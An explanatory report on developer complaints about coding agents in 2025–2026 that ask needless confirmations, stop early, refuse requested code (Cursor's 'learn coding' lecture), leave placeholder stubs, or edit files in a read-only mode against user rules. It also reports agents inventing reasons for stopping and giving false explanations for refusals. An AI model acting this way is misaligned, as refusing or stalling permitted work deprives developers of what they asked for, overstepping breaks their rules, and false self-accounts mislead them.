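# Developer complaints about coding assistants that stall, over-ask or withhold work, 2025–2026

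## How a coding agent's turn works and where it can stall

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to carry out a programming task. Examples include Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The developer describes what the program should do, and the agent works out how to build it. Anthropic says a chatbot answers a question and waits, whereas Claude Code's user can watch it work, redirect it or walk away.

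Since 2025 developers have complained that their coding agents offer to do work that was already requested, ask for confirmation they have already been given, or stop partway. Other developers complain of over-action, in which the agent does work they had not asked for or makes a decision they wanted to make themselves. A change that reduces one complaint can increase the other, so it matters exactly what went wrong in each case.

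A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user message and returning control to the user. The harness is the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the tools, the permission rules and the default settings. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses, and a developer can often run several models in the same harness.

### The agent loop

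*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the cycle at the centre of Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model may respond with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as list the files in a folder. The harness then carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model instead responds with a message to the user and no tool call, the loop ends, the harness displays the message, and the cursor returns to the input box. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

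Claude Code also stops its loop when the model replies without calling a tool. In Anthropic's example, a user asks it to fix the failing tests for one source file. The model calls a tool to run the tests and gets back three failures. It reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports the fix in a single sentence with no tool call, so the loop stops. A progress note sent with a tool call would not stop it. Anthropic's documentation counts this example as four turns because it defines a turn as one pass through the loop.

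This rule doesn't check whether the work is complete. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, calls the harness "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. Copilot's harness sends one signal whenever the loop stops. A second signal, which means the task is complete, appears only if the model explicitly issues it. In ordinary interactive use, the harness does nothing when the second signal is missing. In autopilot mode, which is for unattended runs, it inserts a message in the user's place telling the model to keep working, and the loop starts again. Documentation for end users can be less precise about how a turn ends. OpenAI's *Prompting* says the process ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it, but Bolin notes that the final message may also be a follow-up question.

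This is why a polite closing question barely inconveniences a chat user but halts an agent. A chatbot that explains a concept and then asks whether the user would like an example has already delivered the explanation, and the user can ignore the question. An agent's job is usually to change files, so if its closing message proposes the change instead of making it, the files stay as they were until somebody replies. A developer who is watching the screen loses a few seconds, but one who started the job before going to bed loses the night. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to one of the company's 2026 models, likewise says that having to type "continue" suits pair programming but wastes the model's ability to run long tasks alone.

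### Renaming a function in twelve files

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function from getUser to fetchUser throughout a project and then run the tests. The name occurs in twelve files. The request can end or pause in six ways.

| Outcome | What the developer sees | Files changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | A report of twelve edited files and passing tests | 12 |
| Trailing offer | A list of the twelve files, then "If you want, I can apply the rename" | 0 |
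| Check-in question | "The name occurs in twelve files. Shall I go ahead?" | 0 |
| Approval prompt | A dialog from the harness that holds the first edit | 0 until the developer accepts |
| Premature stop | "Four files now use the new name. Next, I'll update the other eight." | 4 |
| Refusal | A message declining the task, or a notice that a safety filter stopped it | 0 |

An agent's offer to do more at the end of a reply is harmless if the requested work is done. After completing a rename, it can reasonably write "If you want, I can also update the documentation", and the instructions that Anthropic recommends for Fable 5.1 expressly allow this. The offer stalls the task when it concerns the rename itself. OpenAI has warned developers about this habit in guides to successive generations of its models. *Using GPT-5.1* includes a sample instruction against leaving users to write back "please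 do it", and the current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, still cautions that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The wording of a request can also contribute. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that a request to "suggest some changes" will sometimes produce only suggestions, even if the user wanted the edits. The same page gives developers a choice of two opposite instructions, one that makes the model act by default and one that makes it hold back.

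Check-in questions are easy to confuse with clarifying questions, which concern something the request leaves open and the agent cannot find out for itself. If the project contains two unrelated functions called getUser, the agent has good reason to ask which one the developer means. If it guesses, it can do the wrong work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 recorded sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. In 26.95% of the episodes the agent had misinterpreted the request, and in 44.10% of those the developer had left a consequential gap in the instructions. For instance, one developer asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, and got infinite scrolling.

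So a blanket ban on questions would be a mistake, and neither company proposes one. Under OpenAI's current guide, the model should stop only for a significant change of scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible or destructive step. Both companies also suggest ways to ask without halting. Anthropic recommends instructing the model to do everything that doesn't depend on the answer before it asks. In the example, that means renaming every use that clearly belongs to the intended function. OpenAI describes a tool that lets the model post a question and continue with other work while it waits.

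Unlike a check-in question, an approval prompt appears before the turn has ended. The model has requested an edit, and the harness is holding it. Developers can usually change this behaviour in the settings. In Claude Code, they can approve in advance a tool or a family of commands, such as everything that starts with "npm", or switch to a mode that accepts all file edits. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, Codex combines a sandbox that limits what the agent can touch with an approval policy that sets when it must ask. If a Claude Code user rejects a request, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Approval prompts and check-in questions are not fully separate. Bolin notes that the Codex harness adds text to the prompt about when the model should ask for permission to run a command, so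 a question in the model's words may originate in the harness.

The premature stop is perhaps the most confusing to watch. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that deep in a long session, the model can occasionally end its turn by stating what it will do next without making a tool call. A developer may read "Next, I'll update the other eight" as a progress report and wait for work that isn't happening, because the loop treats a message without a tool call as final. Anthropic also reports that the model can suggest a fresh session or trim its own work when a conversation grows very long, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

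A refusal occurs when the model writes a message declining the task or a separate safety classifier stops the response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says developers can usually get an answer by retrying on another model. Classifiers also block harmless work. With Fable 5.1, asking whether a program compiles without errors is more likely to trigger a refusal than asking whether it contains bugs.

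### Stalls from the model, the harness and plain faults

Users describe very different problems in nearly the same words. In *Agent interrupted mid-task*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer reports that the agent adds a heading and stops before writing the text beneath it, or creates a to-do list and halts before the next item. Typing "Continue working" makes it resume. The model may have stopped prematurely, but the problem occurred with more than one model within a few hours, and a respondent asks about the internet connection and any VPN. In *Cursor keeps interrupting its responses and can't execute completely at one time*, posted about a May 2026 version, the user has to type "continue" repeatedly. A respondent first suspects a known bug that produces a false message about an interrupted response. The user says no such message appears and is then asked for the request ID and a screenshot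 showing whether Cursor displays its completion mark or hangs. Without such details, readers of the thread can't tell whether the model ended its turn or something cut it off.

Every successful response from Anthropic's models carries a code for why it ended: a natural finish, a tool call, a length limit, a full context window (the most text the model can take in at once) or a refusal. Rate limits and server failures produce errors instead. These codes and errors distinguish most faults from choices the model made, but they don't distinguish finished tasks from abandoned ones. A message reporting that twelve files were renamed and a message promising to rename eight more both count as natural finishes.

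*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. API errors, which are failures in the exchange between programs, accounted for 18.3% of the symptoms, terminal problems for 14% and command failures for 12.7%. These percentages are not shares of all stalls. The researchers used only reports that the maintainers had closed, and they generally did not count a model's occasional wrong output as a bug.

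The harness can stall a task even when nothing has malfunctioned. A developer may cap the number of passes through the loop or the money a run may spend, and the agent stops when it reaches the cap. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, a limit of two passes would have ended the run before the edit. The harness and the model can also cause a stall together. Anthropic warns that if a developer's software inserts text right after each tool result, the model may pick up the pattern that user text always comes at that point, and end its turn with an empty response.

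Users then tend to blame the model. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company traced weeks of complaints about worse answers to three changes in its software:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. The higher setting had sometimes made the interface appear frozen, so this was itself an attempt to cure an apparent stall. Users said they preferred the more intelligent default, and Anthropic restored it on April 7.
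- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. The model seemed forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep messages short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were about real problems, but that the models themselves had not caused them.

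### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or give way to the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic coding agent might rewrite the database code because the developer insists the bug is there, even though the test results suggest otherwise. One likely source of sycophancy is training on human preferences, since people often favour answers that agree with them. Vendors have worked to reduce it, particularly after OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Some users suspect that training a model to give way less can also make it do less. This is plausible because accepting a false claim and carrying out an instruction without argument are both forms of compliance, and training that weakens the first might weaken the second. But it is also plausible that such training would make a model less likely to ask a needless "Shall I go ahead?",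 since that question is deferential too. In their guides, the vendors give other causes. OpenAI links incomplete answers from GPT-5.1 to excessive concision, and Anthropic links some of Fable 5's behaviour to the token countdown.

### What forum posts and session logs can show

A forum post can show that a behaviour occurs and angers someone, but not how often it occurs, because the post doesn't count the sessions that went well and satisfied users rarely write in. Accounts of the same model also conflict. After two days with Fable 5, Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, described a model that would try almost anything to reach its goal, yet the model's guide includes a warning about early stopping. Both accounts can be accurate. The guides are useful evidence because a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, but they use words like "sometimes"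 and "occasionally" instead of giving rates.

Posts are more useful when they contain specifics. Anthropic admits that it struggled at first to distinguish the early 2026 reports from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. It says that users who sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

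Large collections of logs come closer to measuring frequency, but they are also incomplete. Tang and colleagues studied sessions from developers who had put their chat histories in public repositories or had opted in to a logging tool. They counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so they would have missed someone who silently finished the rename by hand. They found agents that ignored requests not to ask for confirmation, but grouped these cases with others, such as unauthorised destructive commands, as violations of explicit constraints. The whole category made up 38.33% of all episodes, so that figure is not the rate of needless questions.

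A team that keeps its own logs can at least track changes over time, as in the audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from April 2026. But those logs reflect only that team's projects, prompts and settings, so another team using the same model may see different results.

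## Cursor's refusal to write more code, March 2025

In March 2025 a complaint about Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, spread well beyond its users. *Cursor told me I should learn coding* (janswist, 2025), a bug report on the company's forum, recounted about an hour on a trial account spent "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain English and letting the model write it. janswist could not get the program, a racing game, past 750 to 800 lines. When janswist asked why, the model replied with a short lecture.

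The bug report included a screenshot of the reply, which TechRadar's *Coding AI tells developer to write it himself* transcribed: "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work." The reply went on to say that the code seemed to handle the fading of skid marks, and that janswist should develop the logic personally to understand the system and be able to maintain it. It added that writing code for others can lead to dependency and fewer chances to learn. janswist kept telling Cursor to continue and got much the same answer. The advice was a poor fit for janswist, who claimed to be a senior developer trying Cursor on a game because games were unfamiliar.

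The first person to respond on the forum found the message funny, had never seen one like it, and pointed out that janswist didn't seem to be using Agent, the part of Cursor meant for larger jobs. janswist was new to the program and hadn't known about Agent. Another user had three files of more than 1,500 lines each, had never run into such a refusal, and wondered whether a custom rule had caused it. That comparison is limited because the length of a file doesn't show how much of it Cursor wrote, and the user answered "probably not" when janswist asked whether they had used the same inline command. The closest thing to a second case involved a different model, Gemini, which a user said refused to write code when asked in Turkish but started right away when given the same prompt in English.

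### Press coverage

On March 13 Lesslaw-m (2025), another user in the thread, noted that Cursor's refusal was the top story on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. janswist reported almost 40,000 views. Futurism called the reply a "patronizing career recommendation" and asked Cursor for comment. TechRadar asked whether AI can "just walk off the job", though it said the problem didn't seem common. TechSpot compared the model to a helicopter parent. Timing was part of the story's appeal, and BGR set it beside a claim by the head of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that language models had written 95% of the code at a quarter of the companies in its latest batch.

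Several news articles got details of the story wrong. BGR wrote that janswist had fed 750 lines into Cursor, but Cursor had helped to produce them. Futurism and TechSpot both wrongly described the other user's long files as code that Cursor had generated. eWeek's *Worried AI Will Take Your Job?* described "users recounting experiences" of an 800-line limit, although only janswist had reported the limit. These articles all go back to one developer's screenshot, so the amount of coverage is almost no evidence of how often Cursor refused to write code, but a reader who saw several of them could easily have concluded that it happened often.

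### Why the model refused

A later post in the thread offered an explanation of the screenshot. Its writer, presumably a Cursor employee because they refer to Cursor as "we", said janswist appeared to have pressed the button or shortcut for Quick Question, a feature in which Cursor instructs the model that it cannot write any code and must answer in text. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had received both that instruction and a request to keep generating code, and had apparently responded by telling the user to do the work. The normal submit button would probably have produced the code.

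The mistake was easy to make because the same prompt bar took both instructions and questions. According to Cursor's documentation from 2025, Cmd+K or Ctrl+K opened the bar inside the editor. Pressing Enter submitted an instruction to write or change code, while Option+Enter or Alt+Enter asked a question. After getting an answer, a user who wanted code could type "do it". janswist accepted the explanation ("Yes, this") and admitted not having known that Agent was the first choice for generating code. Someone reposted the bug report on Devtalk, another developer forum, under the same title, *Cursor told me I should learn coding*, and a reader there explained that it had been user error.

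If the explanation is right, the harness caused the refusal. That would explain the words "I cannot generate code for you" and why users who worked mainly in Agent hadn't seen anything similar. But the writer was working from a screenshot, hedged with "looks" and "seemingly", and didn't quote the instruction that the model had received. Quick Question also doesn't explain why the game stalled at 750 to 800 lines, because in janswist's account the stall came first and the lecture came in reply to a question about it. The first respondent suspected that the file was too long for the AI's context limit, and janswist later described Cmd+K as suited only to minor improvements and questions. There may have been two separate problems, then, with Cursor struggling to handle a long file and janswist asking about it in a mode that couldn't write code.

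The most popular alternative explanation was speculation on Hacker News, relayed by TechSpot, that the model had picked up the attitude from sites such as Stack Overflow, where experienced programmers often discourage people from asking others to do the whole job. This is a reasonable guess about the tone. An instruction not to write code doesn't supply a reason for refusing, so the model had to produce one, and its training data must have contained many replies telling students to do their own work. But nobody tested the idea, and it can't easily explain the refusal itself, since Cursor had been writing code for janswist until then.

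Chance probably played some part too. Language models generate text with some randomness, so the same instruction could produce a plain "I can't write code here" one time and a lecture the next. janswist believed that anyone could reproduce the problem by making a game with Cmd+K, but no one who replied posted a second example. The repeated refusals don't rule out chance, because Cursor could carry the text of a Quick Question conversation into later requests. Once the model had refused on educational grounds, it may simply have kept doing so. Shilov, in *AI tool tells user to learn coding*, suggested either a hallucination or a deliberate policy for trial accounts. No evidence for such a policy has emerged.

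It seems likely that the harness stopped the model from writing code, while the model's training and some chance produced the lecture. If so, the model did not give the real reason for its refusal. It wrote about dependency and learning when the most likely cause was a wrong key. Developers who believe a model's explanation of its own refusal can end up arguing with it, as janswist did, when they need to change a setting.

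Cursor has since removed this source of confusion, possibly for reasons unrelated to this case. According to Cursor's *Agent mode*, Cmd+K now sends the selected code to Agent, and questions have their own read-only mode called Ask. Ask has drawn the opposite complaint, that its restriction on editing failed. *One aspect of Cursor is absolutely broken* reports that Cursor immediately began changing files after the user asked a question in Ask mode, despite standing rules against unapproved edits.

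### Placeholders where the code should be

Several of the articles about janswist mentioned complaints from ChatGPT users in late 2023 that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and was giving short answers without enough detail. According to TechSpot, OpenAI called the behaviour unintentional and tried to fix it, and TechRadar mentions an upgrade that the company released to do so. These complaints were mostly about answers that left things out, which is also how coding assistants usually withhold work.

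In code, the typical omission is a placeholder, which programmers call a stub. For example, a developer asks for a function that calculates shipping costs and gets one with the right name and inputs but only the comment "TODO: add shipping logic" inside. Programmers write stubs themselves when sketching a design, but a stub is a problem when the developer asked for the finished function. It is also harder to notice than an outright refusal or a pause by a GPT-5 model that offers to do the work instead of doing it. A stub can sit among hundreds of lines of real code, and the program may run normally until something calls the empty function.

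Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of functions from real projects and asked agents to rewrite them. They sorted the differences between the agents' code and the original human code into ten categories, only one of which they labelled an agent failure. That category covers functions left empty, functions that just raise a "not implemented" error, and functions that return a value beside a TODO comment. A function that always returns the same value doesn't automatically qualify, since that may be all it is supposed to do. Stubs are therefore hard to count, because a fake result with no comment next to it can look like a finished function. The study is also a poor guide to how often agents leave stubs, because its main comparison uses only first-stage code that passes the project's existing tests, which an empty function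 would normally fail.

The best measurement comes from an older model on a narrower task. In *LLMigrate*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate parts of the Linux kernel from C into Rust. They counted a translation as lazy if the model skipped a substantial block of code or replaced it, sometimes with a brief comment. This happened in 1.67% of cases when the passage was under 200 lines long and in 47.4% when it was about 700 lines. They suggest that the model may leave code out to get past Rust's strict compiler, which is somewhat plausible because omitted code can't fail to compile. As a remedy, they split each module into single functions, translated them one at a time and put the results back together. With this method and some automatic repair, people had to change less than 15% of the code in three kernel modules.

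Despite the similar line counts, the 700 lines and janswist's 750 to 800 come from cases with little in common. GPT-4o was translating a long passage, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet was helping to extend a game and, by Cursor's account, had instructions not to write code. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026, and an agent that works through a project file by file is already doing something like what Liu and colleagues recommend. The percentages show that omission can become very common as a task gets longer, but they don't measure how often it happens with current coding agents.

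Some researchers try to prevent unfinished code by asking for complete code in the prompt. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt that orders the model not to leave TODO comments, raise a "not implemented" error or write a bare "pass", which is Python's instruction to do nothing. The researchers accepted incorrect programs, and even asked the model to play programmers who were "careless" or "incompetent", but they still had to rule out empty ones.

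Some evidence from prose tasks suggests that extra instructions help. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they added an instruction to be exhaustive, they got 988. A DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712. However, they raised the randomness setting at the same time, so the instruction may not explain the whole increase, and they used only three prompts. One prompt asked for at least eight items, but GPT-4o supplied five, and its answer under the stronger instruction was slightly shorter.

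Users of Google's Gemini models report that instructions made no difference. The developer who posted *Gemini 3.5 Pro (and Flash sometimes) refuses to produce complete code* on Google's developer forum had told the model not to use placeholders, TODOs, mocks or fake helper functions, and had explained that the code was for production. The model still returned comments instead of the logic. The title almost certainly names the wrong model, because the post predates the Gemini 3.5 family. Google introduced that family at its 2026 developer conference, starting with Flash, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 3.5 Flash is here* (2026). In a later thread, *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, users were still asking whether the Pro version would ever come out. The developer probably meant Gemini 3 Pro, since the complaint compares the model with Gemini 3 Flash.

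A second complaint does name Gemini 3. In *Suggestion for model improvement*, Dylan_Rollins wrote that the model, mainly in its Pro version, kept inserting placeholders and drastically simplifying code, with remarks such as "in a real implementation we would", even after being told that the code was for production. According to the post, Gemini 2.5 had not done this. Both developers said Anthropic's Claude models didn't have the problem. Neither included a prompt or sample output, so it is unclear whether they were working on unusually long files.

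Placeholders look like the more persistent grievance, though they are less newsworthy. They appear in research on GPT-4o from early 2025 and in complaints about Gemini 3, which Google released that November. janswist could also get around the problem simply by using Agent, while the Gemini users had already tried the obvious fix and said it had failed. Dylan_Rollins suggested that the model should work out whether the user wants production code or only a design sketch, and should at least warn the user when it has left placeholders in. The reply on Google's behalf thanked the developer and promised to file a feature request.

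## GPT-5 and Codex models that offer to act instead of acting, 2025–2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, then versions trained for coding agents, including GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. OpenAI also calls its own harness Codex, but many of the complaints come from developers who ran a Codex model in Cursor. They said the agent proposed work they had already requested, or announced that it was ready to begin and then didn't. This was easier to notice than a placeholder left in a file. Cursor and OpenAI both tried to correct the behavior by rewriting the models' instructions, and OpenAI still publishes instructions of this kind for GPT-6.2.

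### Reports from users

In *Constantly asking for permission*, a short thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer writes that an agent that used to work alone has suddenly begun asking about instructions the developer has already given and confirmed, and now gets nothing done. The thread has no visible date, but it is probably from autumn 2025, because a reply complains about charges for Sora 2, a video model that OpenAI released at the end of that September.

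Over-training, which the developer raises as a possible cause, seems unlikely because the agent behaved the same way with GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1, and OpenAI would have had to over-train both. A change in the developer's own instructions, or in something OpenAI runs for both models, would better explain the behavior. But the developer posted no prompt or log and didn't say what the agent was for, and the one substantial reply mostly attacks OpenAI's management.

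In September 2025, a developer started a thread on Cursor's forum titled *GPT-5-Codex is hesitant and stops before what you give it is truly*. The developer had heard that Codex runs nonstop until the job is done, but reported that in Cursor it kept pausing for instructions during a simple refactor (reorganising code without changing what it does). It also ignored a rule about fixing lint errors, the mistakes that an automatic checker flags. Another user had watched GPT-5 work from start to finish at high reasoning effort, whereas the Codex version stopped three times. A third said it stopped after writing one paragraph, without making any edits.

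These users blamed the Codex version, but others in the thread had the same trouble with ordinary GPT-5. One had constantly told it to stop describing what it would do and do it. Another reported that the stops began once the context window had filled up and Cursor had summarised the conversation once or twice, and that they went away in a new chat. This user said other models could carry on through ten or twenty summaries.

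One user posted a longer run, which lasted 17 minutes, consumed 1.8 million tokens and cost $1.18, but had little success. The user had asked Codex to check and refine a project against its documentation. By the user's account, it wrote a new script, added a test for that script and made a few minor edits elsewhere. The model could therefore stray from the task in the same harness where it stopped too early for another developer.

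Some people in the thread suspected Cursor of sabotaging the model to use up tokens. Another user quoted OpenAI's warning that GPT-5-Codex was "not a drop-in replacement for GPT-5" and needed significantly different prompting, and concluded that everyone would have to wait until Cursor's developers had adapted their prompt. Cursor later published an account that largely supports this guess.

By December 2025, developers were making similar complaints about the next generation of models. In *GPT 5.1 Codex models*, also on Cursor's forum, a user describes telling the model to continue with an action plan. It replied that it had reviewed the task's status and was ready to proceed. When the user confirmed, it sometimes made a few changes and then stopped again, saying it needed more time. The user had tried four settings of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had no custom rules limiting its independence,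 so such rules can't explain the stalling. Another user reported that the models asked for approval after every step of a plan and still didn't complete it.

The best evidence in the thread is a series of messages one user copied from a session. The user wanted a large block of code moved out of a file. The model first asked whether to move everything at once or in smaller steps, and the user answered "take your time". It then asked permission to proceed four times in a row. The user typed "yes" each time and waited a minute or two for the next question. In the last of the four messages, the model said the removal was still incomplete "to avoid breaking the app".

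The opening clarifying question was reasonable, and because the user replied "take your time" without choosing either option, asking once more was defensible. The three requests after the first "yes" were check-in questions. Four of the five messages mention the size of the job or the code it would remove, and a different user in the thread found that the models "completely choked up" on a file of 10,000 lines and seemed unable to delete from large files. Perhaps the model kept asking because it was bad at making the edit. The user copied only the questions, so there is no way to tell what the model did between them or whether it finished.

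Several people in the same thread liked these models. One called them excellent at completing most tasks in a single attempt, but complained about plans and big refactors. Another, who had used the series in both Cursor and OpenAI's harness, ranked it second only to Claude Opus 4.5 for code with clear inputs and outputs, but found it weaker on projects with many connected parts. A third disliked the short replies but was getting working code. The models may do better on self-contained functions because these take few steps and offer few places to pause.

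The thread also contains a failure that a question would have prevented. A developer wanted a notification badge moved from one tab to another. The model searched a directory that didn't exist, made 20 to 30 tool calls there and reported that the project had no such interface. The developer suspected the cause was a Cursor feature that keeps parallel copies of a project, and thought the model should have asked once where to look. An OpenAI employee replied that the company was working with Cursor to optimise GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for its harness and wanted more reports of this kind.

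*All automations are stopping early as of today* describes a later case involving Cursor Automations, which are agent runs that start without a person present. A developer had several running on GPT-5.3-Codex, and they had worked for a couple of weeks. Then one day, runs from every template began ending after about a minute, just after a line such as "next I'm checking prior PR review threads". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) When the developer asked an agent why it had stopped, it invented a reason or apologised and asked whether to continue.

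This is stronger evidence than the other threads provide because the developer could compare the same automations before and after the change, and a Cursor employee confirmed a recent issue in which the model stopped after a few steps instead of completing the task. Cursor was investigating it with the model's provider. In the meantime, the employee recommended GPT-5.4, which had worked for another user. The problem started suddenly, which suggests that something changed at Cursor or OpenAI, but the employee didn't say what.

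### Trailing offers

Many models also end their replies with an offer when the work is complete, and they can keep doing so after a user asks them to stop. In *Don't Change the Topic With an LLM*, a post on the developer site DEV, Really Him describes telling GitHub's Copilot to stop ending every turn with a sentence that starts "If you…". Copilot agreed, but ended the same reply with "If you want, tell me your preferred style in one line". It acknowledged the mistake when Really Him told it to reread its answer and find the failure.

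Really Him has seen the same pattern from ChatGPT and Claude, thinks a model gets stuck in a role as a conversation goes on, and suggests starting a new session with the preference stated at the start. This is plausible, since a long conversation full of replies that end in offers gives the model many examples to imitate. But part of the advice came from ChatGPT, and a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The post also doesn't identify which of the several models available in Copilot was used.

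An offer like Copilot's takes the reader a few seconds to read. More seriously, a model that habitually ends with an offer may leave the last part of the task undone, because unfinished work is the easiest thing to offer. In the example of renaming a function in twelve files, the developer also asked the agent to run the tests. If the agent edits the files and ends with "If you want, I can run the tests", it is offering to do something the developer already requested. Some users suspect that vendors tune models this way to keep people engaged, but the habit could stall work whatever its cause.

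OpenAI's own instructions leave some room for models to offer work instead of doing it. The sample system prompt in OpenAI's *Model guidance*, a guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, directs the model to implement, test and refine without waiting for a prompt at each step. But its instructions for final messages direct the model to "Offer logical next steps (tests, commits, build) briefly", so tests appear both as work to do now and as something to propose afterwards. As a partial safeguard, the model must mark every item in its plan as done, blocked or cancelled before it finishes. However, the prompt also allows it to label tests and broad refactors as optional next steps and leave them out of the plan, so the check doesn't cover them. Nobody has published a test of whether models use this loophole.

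### Cursor's instruction to implement instead of proposing

Cursor's *Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models* (December 4, 2025) explains how the company adapted its harness to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Optimizing Agent Harness for OpenAI Codex Models in Production* (2025), a summary by ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, quotes the main instructions. Cursor was trying to prevent cases where a user switched to another window and later found that the agent had been waiting for permission.

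In the new instruction, Cursor told the model to assume that users wanted it to change code or run tools unless they explicitly asked for a plan or otherwise made clear that they didn't want code. Cursor added that "it's bad to output your proposed solution in a message" and that the model should implement the change and try to resolve obstacles itself. The model would violate this instruction if it listed twelve files and then offered to rename the function, or if it said that it was ready to proceed. Cursor used even stronger wording for its Cloud Agents, which run remotely while the user does something else.

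ZenML objects that an agent with more freedom can do more damage when it is wrong, and that Cursor didn't discuss how to recover from a mistaken action. Cursor did run commands in a sandbox that blocks unauthorised file access and network activity. This prevents some of the damage, but not permitted edits that the developer didn't want.

Cursor had also caused some of the stalling itself. At one point it told Codex in the system prompt to "take care to preserve tokens and not be wasteful", and noticed that the model became less likely to take on ambitious tasks or explore a large project. Sometimes the model stopped, explained that it wasn't supposed to waste tokens and wrote, "I don't think it's worth continuing with this task!" OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt precedence over the user's message, so a general instruction to save tokens could override a specific request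 for a big refactor. Users can't normally see the system prompt, so they would probably have concluded that the model was lazy. The model's explanation seems to have been correct, unlike the one given in Cursor's March 2025 refusal.

Two other findings from Cursor bear on the forum complaints. Codex used a tool for finding lint errors reliably only when the prompt specified when to use it, which fits the September report of an ignored lint rule. And when the harness discarded the reasoning that the model writes between tool calls, performance on Cursor's internal benchmark fell by 30%, compared with the 3% drop that OpenAI had measured for ordinary GPT-5 on a different benchmark. The model lost track of subgoals and worked out earlier steps again. An agent that has lost track of the eight files it still has to rename may stop before renaming them, so missing reasoning is a plausible cause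 of premature stops, perhaps including those that one user saw after Cursor summarised a conversation. But the 30% drop is in overall task performance, and Cursor didn't report how many of the failures were early stops.

The action instruction doesn't seem to have been enough. Cursor announced in *GPT 5.1 Codex Max Available in Cursor* that it had worked with OpenAI to optimise the harness for the new model. On December 5 Mirshod W (2025) asked in that thread when the problems would be fixed, and someone replying for Cursor said the optimisation was still going on. So the user who kept getting "ready to proceed" from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was probably using a harness that already contained the new instruction. Cursor published no count of such stops from before or after the change.

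Cursor has continued to write separate prompts for each model. When adding a model, the company starts from the harness of the most similar existing one, then runs tests and has employees try the new model, according to Heule and Katz's April 2026 post *Continually improving our agent harness*. They describe an unnamed model that began refusing work as its context window filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. They called this "context anxiety" and reduced it by adjusting the prompt. They also found that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally than Claude, which may be why a remark about wasting tokens had such a large effect.

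### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's April 2025 guide to GPT-4.1 already recommended reminding an agent to keep going until it had resolved the user's request. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered such instructions as a way to control how eager the agent was. *GPT-5 for Coding*, an OpenAI tip sheet from August 2025, includes a sample prompt that forbids the model to ask a person to "confirm or clarify assumptions, as you can always adjust later". Under this prompt, the model should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it for the user to review afterwards. This works well for code under version control, where a developer can undo an edit in seconds, but badly when the agent has deleted a database.

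A copy of OpenAI's longer *GPT 5 prompting guide* recommends a similar prompt, along with higher reasoning effort, to developers who want the model to ask fewer clarifying questions and return to the user less often. The prompt instructs the model to keep going until the request is "completely resolved". The guide also has a template for developers who want the opposite. It limits the model to about two tool calls of research, and if the model needs more, it must report to the user and wait for confirmation. A developer who copied the wrong template could produce the behaviour that others were complaining about.

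OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide*, dated November 13, 2025, warns that on long tasks the model "may end prematurely without reaching a complete solution", and adds that developers can correct this by prompting. It recommends the instruction "Be extremely biased for action". Under this instruction, the model should go ahead with an edit even if the user's order is somewhat ambiguous. If the user asks a question such as "should we do x?" and the answer is yes, the model should also do x.

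OpenAI's second change, meant to stop unnecessary offers, risks the opposite complaint, that the model acts when it wasn't asked to. A developer who asks whether getUser should be called fetchUser may only want an opinion, but would get edits to twelve files. The instruction makes an exception if the user explicitly pauses or redirects the model, but someone who thinks they are only asking a question has no reason to do that.

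The guide also suggests giving the model a to-do list tool, with a rule that no item may be pending when the turn ends. The model has to complete each item or cancel it with a brief reason. This is more specific than telling it to persist, because an agent that has renamed only four of twelve files would have an open item on its list. It could still cancel the item, but the user would see the cancellation.

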